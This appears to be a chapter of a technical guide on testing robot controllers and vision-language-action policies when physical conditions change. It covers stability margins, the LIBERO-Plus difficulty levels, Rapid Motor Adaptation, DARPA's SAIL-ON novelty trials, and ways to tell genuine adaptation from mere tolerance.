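These fractions are shorthand for differential equations, with s standing for the rate of change. If u is the command and y the output, P₁ means dy/dt = −y + 100u, a system that settles when left alone. P₃ means dy/dt = y + 100u, a system whose output keeps growing when left alone. P₂ is P₁ with two lags of 0.025 seconds each, which a slow sensor or motor might add.

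Without feedback, P₁ and P₂ respond almost identically to a constant command of 1, with both outputs climbing smoothly to 100 over a few seconds. JuliaControl points out that noisy measurements would make the two very difficult to tell apart. P₃'s output grows without limit under the same command.

Now close the loop. Under unit feedback, the command is the difference between a target r and the output, u = r − y. Substituting this into the equations for P₁ and P₃ gives

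dy/dt = −101y + 100r for P₁, and dy/dt = −99y + 100r for P₃.

Both settle within a few hundredths of a second, just below and just above the target. For P₂, the behaviour of the loop depends on the polynomial (s + 1)(0.025s + 1)² + 100, which expands to

0.000625s³ + 0.050625s² + 1.05s + 101.

A loop with a cubic like this is stable only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the outer two. Here the middle product is about 0.053 and the outer one about 0.063, so the lags that hardly showed in the recorded response make the loop unstable, and y oscillates in ever wider swings.

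One standard measure of distance ranks these pairs of systems in the wrong order. It takes the largest difference between two systems' responses to a steady oscillation, across all frequencies. By this measure, JuliaControl finds that P₁ is 4.84 from P₂ and infinitely far from P₃.

The ν-gap, which Glenn Vinnicombe introduced, corrects this by scaling the difference. For systems with one input and one output it is

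δ(P₁, P₂) = the maximum over all frequencies of |P₁ − P₂| / (√(1 + |P₁|²) · √(1 + |P₂|²)),

provided that the pair also meets a technical condition on how a certain curve winds around the origin. If the pair doesn't, the distance is 1, its largest possible value. *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (2026) gives a geometric reading: project both systems' frequency responses onto a sphere and find the greatest distance between them. The scaling makes sense because feedback suppresses differences between two strong responses. For P₁ and P₃ at frequency ω the fraction comes to 200/(ω² + 10,001), which peaks at ω = 0 with a value of 0.02. For P₁ and P₂ the ν-gap is 0.888. The pair that behaves alike under feedback is now close together, and the pair that doesn't is far apart.

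Every stable feedback loop has a stability margin, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the loop is from instability. *Extension of the ν-metric* (2010) states that a controller that stabilises one system also stabilises a second if the ν-gap between them is less than the margin of its loop with the first system. Papageorgiou and Lanzon (2006), in *Distance measures, RS conditions and RP guarantees*, add that a smaller distance guarantees a smaller difference in performance.

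Unit feedback on P₁ has a margin of about 0.71. This is larger than the gap of 0.02 between P₁ and P₃, so the theorem guarantees that the same feedback stabilises P₃. The gap between P₁ and P₂ is 0.888, which is larger than the margin, so the theorem doesn't guarantee stability for P₂, and the feedback fails there.

A controller can still work without the guarantee. If it responds a fifth as strongly, with u = 0.2(r − y), its margin on P₁ is only about 0.21, but it stabilises P₂ easily. The cubic test shows that any strength below about 0.84 would work. Whether P₂ is a hard test depends on the controller, as it did with the two motor rules.

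The guarantee does not carry over to a neural controller, because the theorem applies only to linear systems with linear controllers whose rules stay fixed over time. A linear controller responds twice as strongly to an error twice as large, and its response to two errors together is the sum of its responses to each. A neural network generally has neither property. It can react sharply to one camera image and barely at all to a similar one, so no single margin describes it. An engineer can approximate the network by a linear rule near one operating point, but any guarantee then holds only near that point. The theorem also doesn't cover controllers that adapt, even those without a neural network. For example, a controller that estimates b from past movements and divides its commands by the estimate isn't linear, even though the motor is.

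Stability is also less than what most robot tests require, since an arm can move smoothly and stably to the wrong basket.

The example still matters for choosing stages. An evaluator might judge the size of a change by replaying the same recorded commands in the old and new environments and comparing the results. This test uses no feedback and would have put P₂ in the easiest stage and P₃ in the hardest. Changes in timing, like the one that made most of the robot policies fail in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, call for particular caution.

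### Levels based on measured failure

Some changes have no natural size. LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark that Fei and colleagues released in October 2025, can replace the wall and table surfaces of a simulated scene with any of 950 textures, and there is no sensible way to say whether brick is further from paint than marble is. The benchmark also turns the camera by 2 to 10 degrees and moves it up to twice as far away, and no formula puts camera changes and texture changes on a common scale. Stages can still be ordered by how often controllers fail, because success rates are comparable whatever the change.

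LIBERO-Plus tests vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input. It varies seven factors: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures and image noise. Fei and colleagues started from the 40 tasks of an older benchmark, LIBERO, and generated 500 variants for each factor in each of four task groups, 14,000 in total. They then ran existing models on the variants, removed those that all or most of the models solved, and balanced the rest, leaving 10,030.

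Each variant's level depends on how many of four models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast and UniVLA) solved it. Level 1 contains the variants that all four solved, Level 2 those that three solved, and so on to Level 5, which contains those that none solved.

Ordering levels by how often models fail can reveal difficulty that nobody predicted, but it makes some results circular. For the four models used to set the levels, average success must be 100% at Level 1, 75% at Level 2, 50% at Level 3, 25% at Level 4 and zero at Level 5, so a graph of their scores falls from level to level by definition. Fei and colleagues nevertheless caption such graphs as showing success as the "intensity" of a change increases. They also use L1 to L5 for the strength of image blur and fog, so the same labels have two meanings. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026), a later paper that introduces a policy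 called GAM, repeats the confusion by describing the levels as increasingly severe changes, although a Level 5 variant may involve only a small camera movement that the four models handled badly.

Luck also affects the levels. LIBERO-Plus scores a model by running each variant once (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *RoboSeed*). Suppose single runs also set the levels, and take a group of variants on which each of the four models has an independent 50% chance of success. Although these variants are equally hard, one sixteenth of them would land in Level 1, a quarter in Level 2, three eighths in Level 3, a quarter in Level 4 and one sixteenth in Level 5. If the same models were run again, success would rise from zero to 50% at Level 5 and fall from 100% to 50% at Level 1.

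The choice of models matters even more, because swapping one model for another could have produced a very different set of levels. UniVLA solved 1.8% of the camera variants, so if its runs set the levels, at most 1.8% of the variants can be in Level 1, however slightly the camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT solved 56.4%, partly because it also has a camera on the robot's wrist. A version without the wrist camera solved 10.4%.

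A controller can also have a low failure rate because it ignores the factor being changed. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only about 16 points because the policy largely ignored their wording. Success on one of the four groups of tasks barely changed when Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policy usually went on picking up the original one.

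### How the levels age

Levels based on failure also go out of date. The table gives the success rates on LIBERO-Plus, in percent, that *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* reports. OpenVLA-OFT was the best of the four models used to set the levels.

| Model | All factors | Camera | Starting pose | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 74.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy | 82.4 | 73.4 | 63.3 | 84.0 |
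| π0.5 | 84.6 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 86.0 |
| GAM | 85.5 | 83.1 | 70.0 | 79.1 |

*MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), from the car maker Li Auto, reports a similar 82.5%, compared with 99.0% on the original LIBERO tasks. With scores in the low to mid eighties, the new models solve many variants that used to count as hard. The factors' order of difficulty has changed too. Camera changes were much harder than layout changes for OpenVLA-OFT, but they are slightly easier for GAM. For π0.5, the camera is now the hardest of the seven factors, ahead of the starting pose.

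A label such as "Level 5" therefore describes 2025 models, and it may not describe them consistently. The same table reports 40.8% for π0 on changed starting poses, while Fei and colleagues measured 6.0%. The two figures probably come from different trained versions of the model. If the stronger version had been one of the four models, many pose variants would have moved down a level.

The difficulty of a test also depends on the training data. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs that included new camera angles, lighting and textures but no new starting poses. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% on camera variants, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% on starting poses. The camera tests were the same as before, but the new training data had brought the training range much closer to them.

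### Do scores fall steadily from stage to stage?

If an ordering captures difficulty, most controllers should score lower at each stage than at the one before. Wibowo and colleagues compiled results that can be used to check this. Some come from RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark of how camera-based controllers cope with changed scenes. Its driving tests expose controllers trained in one setting to weather and lighting labelled Easy, Medium and Hard, and separately to new road layouts with roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. The table gives the returns of five of the seven methods.

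| Method | Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | New roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | about 90 | 98 | 65 | 22 | 3.3 |
| PIE-G | about 90 | 57 | 58 | 22 | 12 |
| DrQ | about 38 | 32 | 22 | 23 | 16 |
| SRM | about 92 | 90 | 63 | 45 | 13 |
| SGQN | about 49 | 36 | 30 | 6.4 | 8.9 |

In each of the first three rows, the score rises at some point where it should fall. None of the rises is strong evidence that a later stage was easier. Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training scores from published graphs, so SVEA's gain of about 8 points may partly reflect error in those estimates. The other two rises are one point each, and the comparison includes no measure of chance variation.

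The sizes of the drops between stages are more informative, because they are uneven and differ by method. PIE-G loses about 33 points between training and Easy, nothing between Easy and Medium, and 36 between Medium and Hard. SRM loses almost nothing between training and Easy, then 27 points between Easy and Medium. The labels therefore can't represent equal steps in difficulty for both methods. Whether Hard weather or new roads should come last also depends on the method. New roads were harder for four of the five methods, but Hard weather was slightly harder for SGQN.

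Stages can also look equally hard because a controller has already failed at an earlier one. In RL-ViGen's robot-arm tests, the first level has a new background, the second adds moving light and a recoloured arm, and the third adds a video playing behind the scene. DrQ-v2 scored about 461 in training, then 48, 52 and 45 at the three levels. The small rise at the second level does not show how moving light affects the controller, which had already lost about 90% of its score with the new background.

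Wibowo and colleagues also reanalysed results from Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark that disturbs different parts of the control loop. A controller trained with PPO ran HalfCheetah with random noise added to either its observations or its actions. Without noise, its return was 5,751.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise in observations | Noise in actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 901 (84% loss) | 3,790 (34% loss) |
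| 0.15 | 616 (89% loss) | 3,072 (47% loss) |

Scores fall as the noise increases, so the size of the noise is a sound way to order stages within each column, but it means very little across columns. The smaller observation noise lowered scores far more than the larger action noise, and Wibowo and colleagues caution that equal standard deviations need not be equally strong changes. Most of the drop from observation noise occurred between 0 and the first stage at 0.10, so an evaluator would need stages at, say, 0.02 and 0.05 to locate it.

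In a third test, the researchers added noise to the rewards during training and then evaluated the controllers without it. The return was 6,812 with noise of 0.10, 18% better than the original, and 6,351 with noise of 0.15. These figures don't belong in the same ladder, because they come from separately trained controllers rather than one controller under growing disturbance. Some of the gain may be luck in training.

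### Two numbers for each stage

Evaluators should report the physical size of a change separately from its measured difficulty. They should give the size in ordinary units, such as degrees, kilograms or seconds, next to the training range for the same property. Within one property, they can order the stages by size before running any tests. If a change has no physical size, such as a new texture, they should describe it instead.

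Difficulty should be recorded as a success rate or return for named controllers, with the date and number of runs. Pilot runs are a good way to place stages where controllers sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, but results from the controllers used to set the levels should not count as evidence that the levels get harder. For b = 1.9, the entry would give the size of the change as 0.9 above the middle of a training range from 0.5 to 1.5. It would give the difficulty as the error left after ten steps, which is 35% of the starting error for u = −x and almost none for u = −0.5x. Testing a better controller later would add a difficulty figure to the entry without changing the size.

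## Why is the controller not told that conditions have changed?

The evaluator may have recorded a motor strength of 1.9, but the controller normally receives only x, as it would in use. When a gearbox wears out or a robot steps onto a wet floor, nobody tells the controller the new friction or which part is failing. It has to detect that something has changed, work out what the change implies, and act on it. Telling it that a change has occurred would remove the first of these tasks from the test, and telling it the new motor strength would remove the first two.

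### A condition that the controller cannot observe

Researchers describe this situation with variants of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a loop of states, actions and rewards. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) gives the example of a player who picks up an unfamiliar bat. A few numbers, such as the bat's weight and length, would fully specify how it behaves in every swing, but the player can't observe them directly. The player has learned from other bats which numbers matter and what values are likely, so they don't have to learn to swing from scratch. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) uses the example of a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age or location, which the site has to infer from what they do.

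In the motor example, the hidden number is b, which is either 1 or −1. Suppose x is now 0.5 and the last command was −0.5. If x was 1 before that command, the motor works normally and the next command should be −0.5. If x was 0, the motor is wired backwards and the next command should be +0.5. The current position and last command are the same in both cases, but the correct next commands have opposite signs, so the best policy has to depend on history.

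A controller can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible value of b, and update it after every movement instead of storing the whole history. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris point out that this makes the problem a type of partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden. This type is easy because the hidden part stays fixed throughout a task. They also assume that the agent knows when a change has occurred, as a player knows when someone hands over a new bat.

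An unannounced change at runtime breaks both assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) models this case as a hidden condition that jumps between values, with probabilities that depend on its current value.

### Estimating the strength of the motor

If nothing else affects the system, a single movement reveals b:

b = (x(t+1) − x(t)) / u(t).

The controller can then send u = −x/b, which brings x to zero in one step even with a reversed motor. Suppose b = −1, x starts at 1, and the controller first sends −1. The position goes to 2, so its estimate of b is (2 − 1)/(−1) = −1. The next command is −2/(−1) = 2, which brings x to zero. The table compares this controller with one that is given b from the start and one that cannot adapt. As before, the reward after each step is minus the square of the new error.

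| Controller | Positions after each step | Return over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Told that b = −1 | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| Not told, but estimates b | 2, 0, 0, … | −4 |
| Prevented from adapting (u = −x) | 2, 4, 8, …, 1,024 | about −1.4 million |

Not being told costs 4 points here, while being unable to adapt costs more than a million.

The formula fails when u = 0, because the estimate becomes zero divided by zero. A controller that has reached the target and sends no commands therefore can't detect that the motor has since reversed.

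Noise makes small commands nearly as uninformative. Suppose that each movement also includes a random error e with a standard deviation of 0.05. The estimate becomes b + e/u, so its typical error is 0.05/|u|. That is 0.05 for a command of size 1, but 0.5 for a command of size 0.1. Acting on a poor estimate can be worse than not adapting at all. For example, suppose a half-strength motor (b = 0.5) receives a first command of −0.1 and the random error is 0.04. The position moves from 1 to 0.99, which gives an estimate of 0.1. The controller then sends −9.9, as it would for a very weak motor. This takes x to about −4, four times as far from the target as at the start.

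Evidence from several commands adds up. In the motor example, the belief update that Doshi-Velez and Konidaris use reduces to

new precision = old precision + u²/σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and precision is one divided by the squared uncertainty about b. A command of size 1 adds 400, a command of size 0.1 adds 4, and a zero command adds nothing. It takes a hundred small commands to learn as much as one large one teaches.

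Large commands are risky, though, before the controller has estimated which way they will push. If b is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and x is 1, a first command u leaves a squared error of (1 + u)² or (1 − u)², which averages 1 + u². The average is 2 for the full command of −1, but only 1.04 for a probe of size 0.2. The estimate of b from that probe is typically off by 0.25, which is accurate enough to tell 1 from −1 almost every time. An oversized probe could make a legged robot fall.

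The update also shows why it helps a controller to be told that something has changed, even if it isn't told what. Suppose the motor reverses after a controller has sent it 100 equal commands. The next movement shifts the controller's estimate of b only from 1 to about 0.98, because the new evidence counts for one part in 101. The estimate would reach zero only after 100 movements following the reversal. A controller told that something has changed can discard the old evidence and find the new value in one movement. Without that message, it needs a threshold for how far a movement must differ from its prediction before it discards the old evidence, and a low threshold will make it overreact to noise.

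### Told, not told and unable to adapt: Rapid Motor Adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) made the same comparison in *RMA*, which presents their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, using a four-legged walking robot called the A1. The experiment included controllers with access to the true condition, controllers that had to infer it, and controllers that could neither access nor infer it.

Training had two phases, both in simulation. In the first, the controller received 17 numbers that a real robot would not have, describing the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the ground under the feet. One network, the encoder, compressed these into eight numbers. A second network, the base policy, chose the next movement based on those eight numbers, the robot's current state, and its last action. The two networks learned together by trial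 and error.

In the second phase, the researchers trained an adaptation module to produce the same eight numbers without being given the condition. Its input was the last 50 steps of states and actions, or half a second of movement. This can work for the same reason that the formula for b works. The difference between a joint's commanded and actual motion depends on the load, the ground and the motor. The correct eight numbers were available in the simulator at every moment, so the module could learn by reducing its squared error.

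Kumar and colleagues wanted the module's training data to include plenty of stumbling, so they made the robot walk using the module's own estimates of the eight numbers, which were poor at first. If the base policy had used the correct numbers, the training data would have included only good walking.

The test drew each property from a slightly wider range than training did. The friction range widened from 0.05–4.5 to 0.04–6.0, the maximum load rose from 6 to 7 kg, and the motor strength range widened from 0.90–1.10 to 0.88–1.22. The simulator also redrew the conditions in the middle of episodes without signaling the change, on average every 100 steps in the test and every 250 in training. Because the module used a 50-step history, its input for much of the test mixed data from before and after a change.

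| Controller | What it had to go on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Informed reference controller | The true condition, through the encoder | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | Eight numbers estimated from recent history | 73.5% |
| Robust | No information about the condition | 62.4% |
| System identification | Estimates of the physical properties themselves | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation without its module | No estimate | 52.1% |
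| AWR | Eight numbers tuned on 40,000 steps in the test environment | 41.7% |

An informed reference controller is told the true condition and used for comparison. Here it beat Rapid Motor Adaptation by less than three points, so not knowing the condition explains very few of the failures. Even with that information, the informed controller failed in almost a quarter of episodes.

The 11-point lead over the robust controller is the best measure of what adaptation added, because that controller trained on the same varied conditions but learned one way of walking for all of them. Removing the adaptation module lowered performance by 21 points, but that figure probably overstates the benefit. The base policy had learned to rely on the eight numbers, so without them it did worse than a policy trained without them.

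The system identification row shows that a controller can be given too much to learn. If several combinations of properties have the same effect on the robot's movement, no history can distinguish them. The controller doesn't need to distinguish them as long as the same action is right for all of them.

These figures cover conditions both inside and outside the training range. If the simulator drew every property evenly and independently, about 86% of the test loads and 59% of the motor strengths were inside the range used in training, but at most about one draw in ten had every property inside its range. So most conditions were slightly outside in some respect, and few were far outside. Kumar and colleagues went further outside the range with the real robot, which carried up to 12 kg, twice the training maximum, but they ran only about five trials per setup.

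They also filmed the robot crossing an oily plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet. In the run they plotted, it began to slip after about two seconds, and two of the eight estimated numbers shifted. The robot then recovered its rhythm, pushing somewhat harder, and the estimates stayed at their new values while the ground was slippery. The controller never output a judgment that conditions had changed. The robot crossed successfully in 90% of runs.

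### DARPA's SAIL-ON trials

The US defence research agency DARPA asked AI systems to judge for themselves whether conditions had changed. Its SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023, tested whether they could cope with changes that neither they nor their designers had anticipated. In ASDNews' *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), programme manager Ted Senator set out four steps: recognise that the world has changed, characterise the change, adapt the response, and update the model of the world.

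In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA conceded that a system might need to be told that a change had occurred, and asked applicants to explain how they would minimise or eliminate that need.

*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes trials in which ten teams designed agents and six other teams designed the tests, with a firewall between them. The test domains included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, CartPole and image recognition. An agent first learned the normal version of its domain. Each trial then began with a series of normal instances. At a point the agent didn't know, the evaluators introduced a change that lasted for the rest of the trial. They repeated the trials with the change at different points. For comparison, a baseline agent with no mechanism for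 handling such changes went through the same series.

*Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, by Pinto, Renz and colleagues, describes the protocol in more detail. After each instance, the agent estimates the probability that a change has happened. A detection counts as correct only if the agent raises no alarm before the change and at least one after it. The evaluators score task performance separately and return the agent to its initial state before the next trial so that it can't carry over what it has learned.

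The programme also included tests in which the agent was told that conditions had changed. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* lists two conditions, System Detection and Given Detection, for tests of image classification, document transcription and activity recognition. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)* calls the announcement a "red light", which identifies the first image or video that contained something new. Running the same agent with and without the red light helps show whether it failed to notice the change or noticed it but failed to respond.

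Many of the agents were not learned controllers in the sense used here. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) reports that two of the first three teams to take its Monopoly tests used methods such as planning and probabilistic reasoning. The design of the trials applies to robots more easily than the scores do.

Monopoly also shows that an agent can detect a change that calls for no response. Normally a player must own both Boardwalk and Park Place, the two dark blue properties, before building on either. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, it forms its own colour group, and its owner can build at once. If both turn lime green, no one needs to play differently.

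A higher detection rate did not mean a higher win rate in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), which reports on one agent's trials of 100 games each. In the hardest tests of changed representation, a category that includes a scrambled board, the agent detected 32% of the changes and won 82% of its games. In the hardest tests of changed attributes, such as prices and colours, it detected 75% and won 62%. Without any change, it won 76%. These figures show that detection is a poor substitute for measuring performance. They don't show that detection was useless, because the two kinds of change may differ in how much they affect the game.

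Holder and colleagues similarly concluded from the whole programme that how well agents coped with a change did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it. Characterising the change did not help them much either. Some agents coped without adapting because the change didn't affect anything their method relied on.

People, too, can adapt to a change without noticing it. *NovPhy* (2023) used the SAIL-ON protocol with Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs, and included 47 human players. One change strengthened an upward air current, so players had to adjust their aim slightly. They failed to notice this change more often than any other, but those who missed it adapted as well as those who noticed it.

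### Knowing about a change is not enough

*NovPhy* also tested seven learning agents that received a message when the change arrived. When gravity was inverted, all seven passed at most 1% of levels in the second half of a run of 40. The human players received no message, yet they passed 92% of the last two levels in a run of four. They had some advantages, since they knew what falling objects look like and had to report after each level whether they had noticed anything new. Even so, the agents clearly did not fail for lack of notice. With other changes, success depended on how the agent responded. After a fan appeared that blew objects sideways, one agent passed 6% of levels with its original policy and 73% with an added adaptation method, and it received the message in both cases.

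Zhao reached a similar conclusion in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (April 2026), using a simulated two-legged walker controlled from camera images. When Zhao multiplied the torso's mass by three or five, which hardly alters what the camera shows, the controller's average return fell to about 26 in both cases. The return stayed above 930 with milder changes to friction or joint damping.

Detecting the extra mass was easy. Zhao trained a detector only on normal walking, then tested it on short stretches of normal and altered walking. If one stretch of each kind is picked at random, the detector rates the altered one as more unusual at least 99% of the time. The detector also worked for masses that Zhao had not used to set up the system, such as a torso eight times its normal mass.

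Zhao tried to turn detection into better walking by training a separate "expert" network for each change. The expert adds a correction to the controller's action. Each test used 30 random seeds and ran each seed's starting situation with and without the expert, which removes much of the luck because an easy start helps both runs. The experts raised the return by 5 to 8 points, and the improvement was statistically clear in two separate blocks of 30 seeds. But the return rose only from about 26 to the low thirties, so the walker recovered almost none of what it had lost.

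With weakened motors, the expert lowered the average return from 65 to 48. Individual runs in this condition ranged from total failure to moderate success, and Zhao suggests that the expert learned mostly from this chance variation. Retraining the whole controller on the changed conditions worsened its performance under normal ones.

The detector was good at recognising that something had changed, but not what had changed. Eight methods all did little better than chance at telling the masses used to set up the system from new ones. Detection was also easy mainly for changes of mass. The rule that chooses an expert classed about 99% of the friction and damping cases as normal, although this did little harm because the controller was still walking well. All these results come from a single trained controller, so another training run might give different numbers.

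A controller that fails a test with an unannounced change might have failed even if it had been told. Evaluators can check by repeating the test and giving the controller the new condition. If it still fails, it either can't use the information or has no suitable behaviour to switch to.

### How a test can give the change away

A test can reveal the change to the controller even if none of its inputs indicates it directly. If the simulator restarts before every change and at no other time, the restart signals the change. If the motor always reverses at the fourth step, a controller with memory that has trained on such episodes can learn to count steps. Varying the time of the change, restarting the simulator when nothing changes and including episodes with no change make these shortcuts less useful.

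Agents in the SAIL-ON protocol were not told when conditions would change, but they did have some information about the change. Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know there is only one change per trial, and in their protocol that change is permanent. An agent can therefore stop looking for changes after detecting one, which would be unwise for a robot whose load changes several times a day.

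The controller's inputs can also contain clues that conditions have changed. The agents in *NovPhy* could request a list of all objects on the screen with their outlines and colours, so they could detect a pig of a new colour before the first shot. They could detect a stronger air current only from how the birds flew. Such clues are fair if they would also be present in use, as when a robot's camera shows a new fan, but not if they come from the test software. For example, the list of sensor readings should not get longer whenever the evaluator adds a fault.

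Even the difficulty of the test can reveal that conditions have changed. To measure adaptation, *NovPhy* made sure that the usual solution to each level would stop working after the change. The paper acknowledges that this makes detection trivial, since an agent only has to notice that it has started to lose.

A more serious leak occurs when the test has already appeared in the controller's training, as may have happened with the large robot policies in LIBERO-Pro2.0. SAIL-ON guarded against this by keeping its tests secret. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) describes a Monopoly agent that detected 73.8% of the changes devised by an outside team. That team never told the developers which changes the agent had missed, so that they couldn't tune it to catch them. However, Holder and colleagues note that peer reviewers find it hard to verify results from hidden tests.

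Controllers built on language models could also pick up clues from their written instructions. If the wording matches a published benchmark, the model might process it as a sign of a trick and behave more cautiously than it would in a real kitchen. Evaluators can reduce this risk by phrasing the task as an ordinary user would.

### When the operator would know

In practice, some changes are known in advance. A technician who fits a new gripper knows its weight, and a warehouse system may have a record of every parcel's mass. Hiding this information makes the test harder than the job, so an evaluator might reject a controller that would have worked. Experiments with *CARL* (2021), a benchmark with adjustable physical conditions, also found that giving a controller the condition as an input can make learning easier and improve performance on new conditions.

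Detecting a change can be enough to prevent harm, even if the controller cannot adapt to it. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a SAIL-ON scenario in which an agent scores 1 for completing its mission, 0 for failing it, and 0.5 for detecting the change and calling the mission off. A delivery robot that stops and asks for help when its wheels start to slip would deserve similar credit.

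The test should therefore give the controller whatever information it would have in use, with the same delays and errors. Operators mistype weights, and parcels get the wrong labels. If someone gives the motor controller the value b = 1 when the motor is reversed, the formula u = −x/b becomes u = −x, the rule that fails with a reversed motor. A controller that checks the information it receives against its first movement would detect the mistake immediately.

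## How can a test tell adaptation from mere tolerance?

Success under a changed condition may come from either adaptation or tolerance, because a controller that works out b from its first movement can get the same score as the fixed rule u = −x. The estimating controller ends exactly on target at any constant b other than zero, while the fixed rule's result depends on b. If success means ending within 1% of the starting error, both controllers succeed at every b between 0.5 and 1.5, so a suite with only mild stages would rate them as equals. The fixed rule starts to fail when b rises to about 1.63, and its errors become large only near b = 2 and beyond.

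Harsher stages separate these two, but passing them doesn't show that an unfamiliar controller adapts, because some other fixed rule might have passed them too. An evaluator can also compare the controller with the best single fixed policy, check whether it improves with experience, erase or swap its memory, and withhold new observations after the change, though each of these tests can mislead.

### Comparison with the best fixed policy

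For the motor, a fixed rule of the form u = −kx multiplies the error by 1 − kb at each step, so we can calculate how well such a rule could do. If b can be anything from L to H, both positive, the gain k = 2/(L + H) minimizes the worst-case size of this multiplier, which is then (H − L)/(H + L).

| Range of b | Best gain k | Largest multiplier | Largest error after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
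| 0.5 to 2.1 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 to 2.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Either −1 or 1 | none works | at least 1 | at least 1 |

The rule u = −x fails at b = 2.1, but a fixed rule with a slightly smaller gain succeeds everywhere from 0.5 to 2.1. An evaluator who compared a learned controller with u = −x would therefore attribute its success to adaptation, even though a fixed rule can also succeed. Over the wider range in the third row, no fixed gain is fast enough.

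Nobody can calculate the best fixed policy for a walking robot, so the evaluator has to train one on the full range of test conditions, with no memory and no information about which condition it is in. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), such a policy usually sacrifices some performance because training over a wide range can favour conservative actions that work across many conditions but are less than ideal for any one of them. The robust controller in the Rapid Motor Adaptation experiment was this kind of baseline, and it finished 11 points behind the adaptive controller.

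Comparing an adaptive controller with a fixed one is reliable only if both are trained well. A badly trained fixed policy makes its rival look adaptive. Poor training can also make the adaptive controller lose for reasons unrelated to adaptation, as happened with RL² in Packer and colleagues' study.

As a shortcut, researchers often disable part of an adaptive controller and call the rest the fixed policy. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) tested a four-legged robot with altered joint limits and body weights. Its "no adaptation" version always received the description of a standard robot, while the adaptive versions estimated the body from recent movement and performed nearly as well as an informed reference controller. However, the "no adaptation" version had learned to rely on a correct description. Its failures therefore show the effect of wrong information,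 and a policy trained without a description might have done better.

Uniform performance across conditions does not reliably show whether a controller adapts. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) treats a nearly flat error across payloads as a sign that the controller ignores the payload. But the estimating motor controller's error is also flat, at zero. The paper's figures for failed and healthy training runs also overlap. The error varied across payloads by 0.010, 0.025, 0.030 and 0.048 radians in four failed runs, and by an average of 0.045 radians in six healthy runs.

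### Improvement with experience

An adaptive controller should get better as it gathers evidence, which an evaluator can check by repeating the same small task under the same condition. Suppose b = 1.5 and each attempt allows one command from x = 1. The fixed rule overshoots by 0.5 every time. The estimating controller overshoots by 0.5 on its first attempt and hits the target on every later one.

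The task has to restart for each attempt, because ordinary feedback shrinks even the fixed rule's error from step to step within a single attempt. Physical progress can also look like adaptation. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) moved a robot's camera by the same amount either before the task or partway through it. The policy X-VLA succeeded in 1.3% of runs with the early change and 12.4% with the late one. The late change probably did less harm because the robot had already made progress with the original view, so the higher success rate is not evidence that the policy adjusted to the new view.

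Averages can also improve because the hard cases drop out. Suppose half the test environments are easy, and a task there takes 4 seconds and never fails. In the other, hard half, a task takes 8 seconds and fails 20% of the time, and a failure ends the run. Even if no controller learns anything, the average time falls from 6 seconds on the first task to 4.4 seconds on the eleventh, because about nine in ten of the hard runs have ended by then.

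### Erasing or swapping the memory

If a controller stores its evidence in memory, wiping that memory should undo the benefit. With the motor reversed and x back at 1, the estimating controller would again send −1 and move to 2. The test has to take place under a changed condition, because at b = 1 the controller's starting assumption is correct and wiping its memory does no harm.

Swapping memories is more revealing because it produces the specific mistake expected from the transplanted memory, which general disruption would be unlikely to do. If a controller with a normal motor receives the stored estimate b = −1, it sends +1 from x = 1 and moves to 2.

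Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, did both with agents in simulated games. Their agent keeps at most its last 32 steps in full and carries older experience in a small summary that it regularly rewrites. In one game, it repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and then a door, which stay in the same places. It opened 29.1 doors in 500 steps, while a version trained without a carried summary opened 2.0. Clearing the summary removed its benefit in all four games. When the researchers inserted a summary from a different room, the agent tended to go to where the key had been in that other room.

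Clearing an agent's memory can exaggerate how much the memory helps. In a card-counting game, the agent with a cleared summary did much worse than the version trained without one, because it had never learned to play with an empty summary. The version trained without a summary is therefore the better baseline for measuring how much the memory helps.

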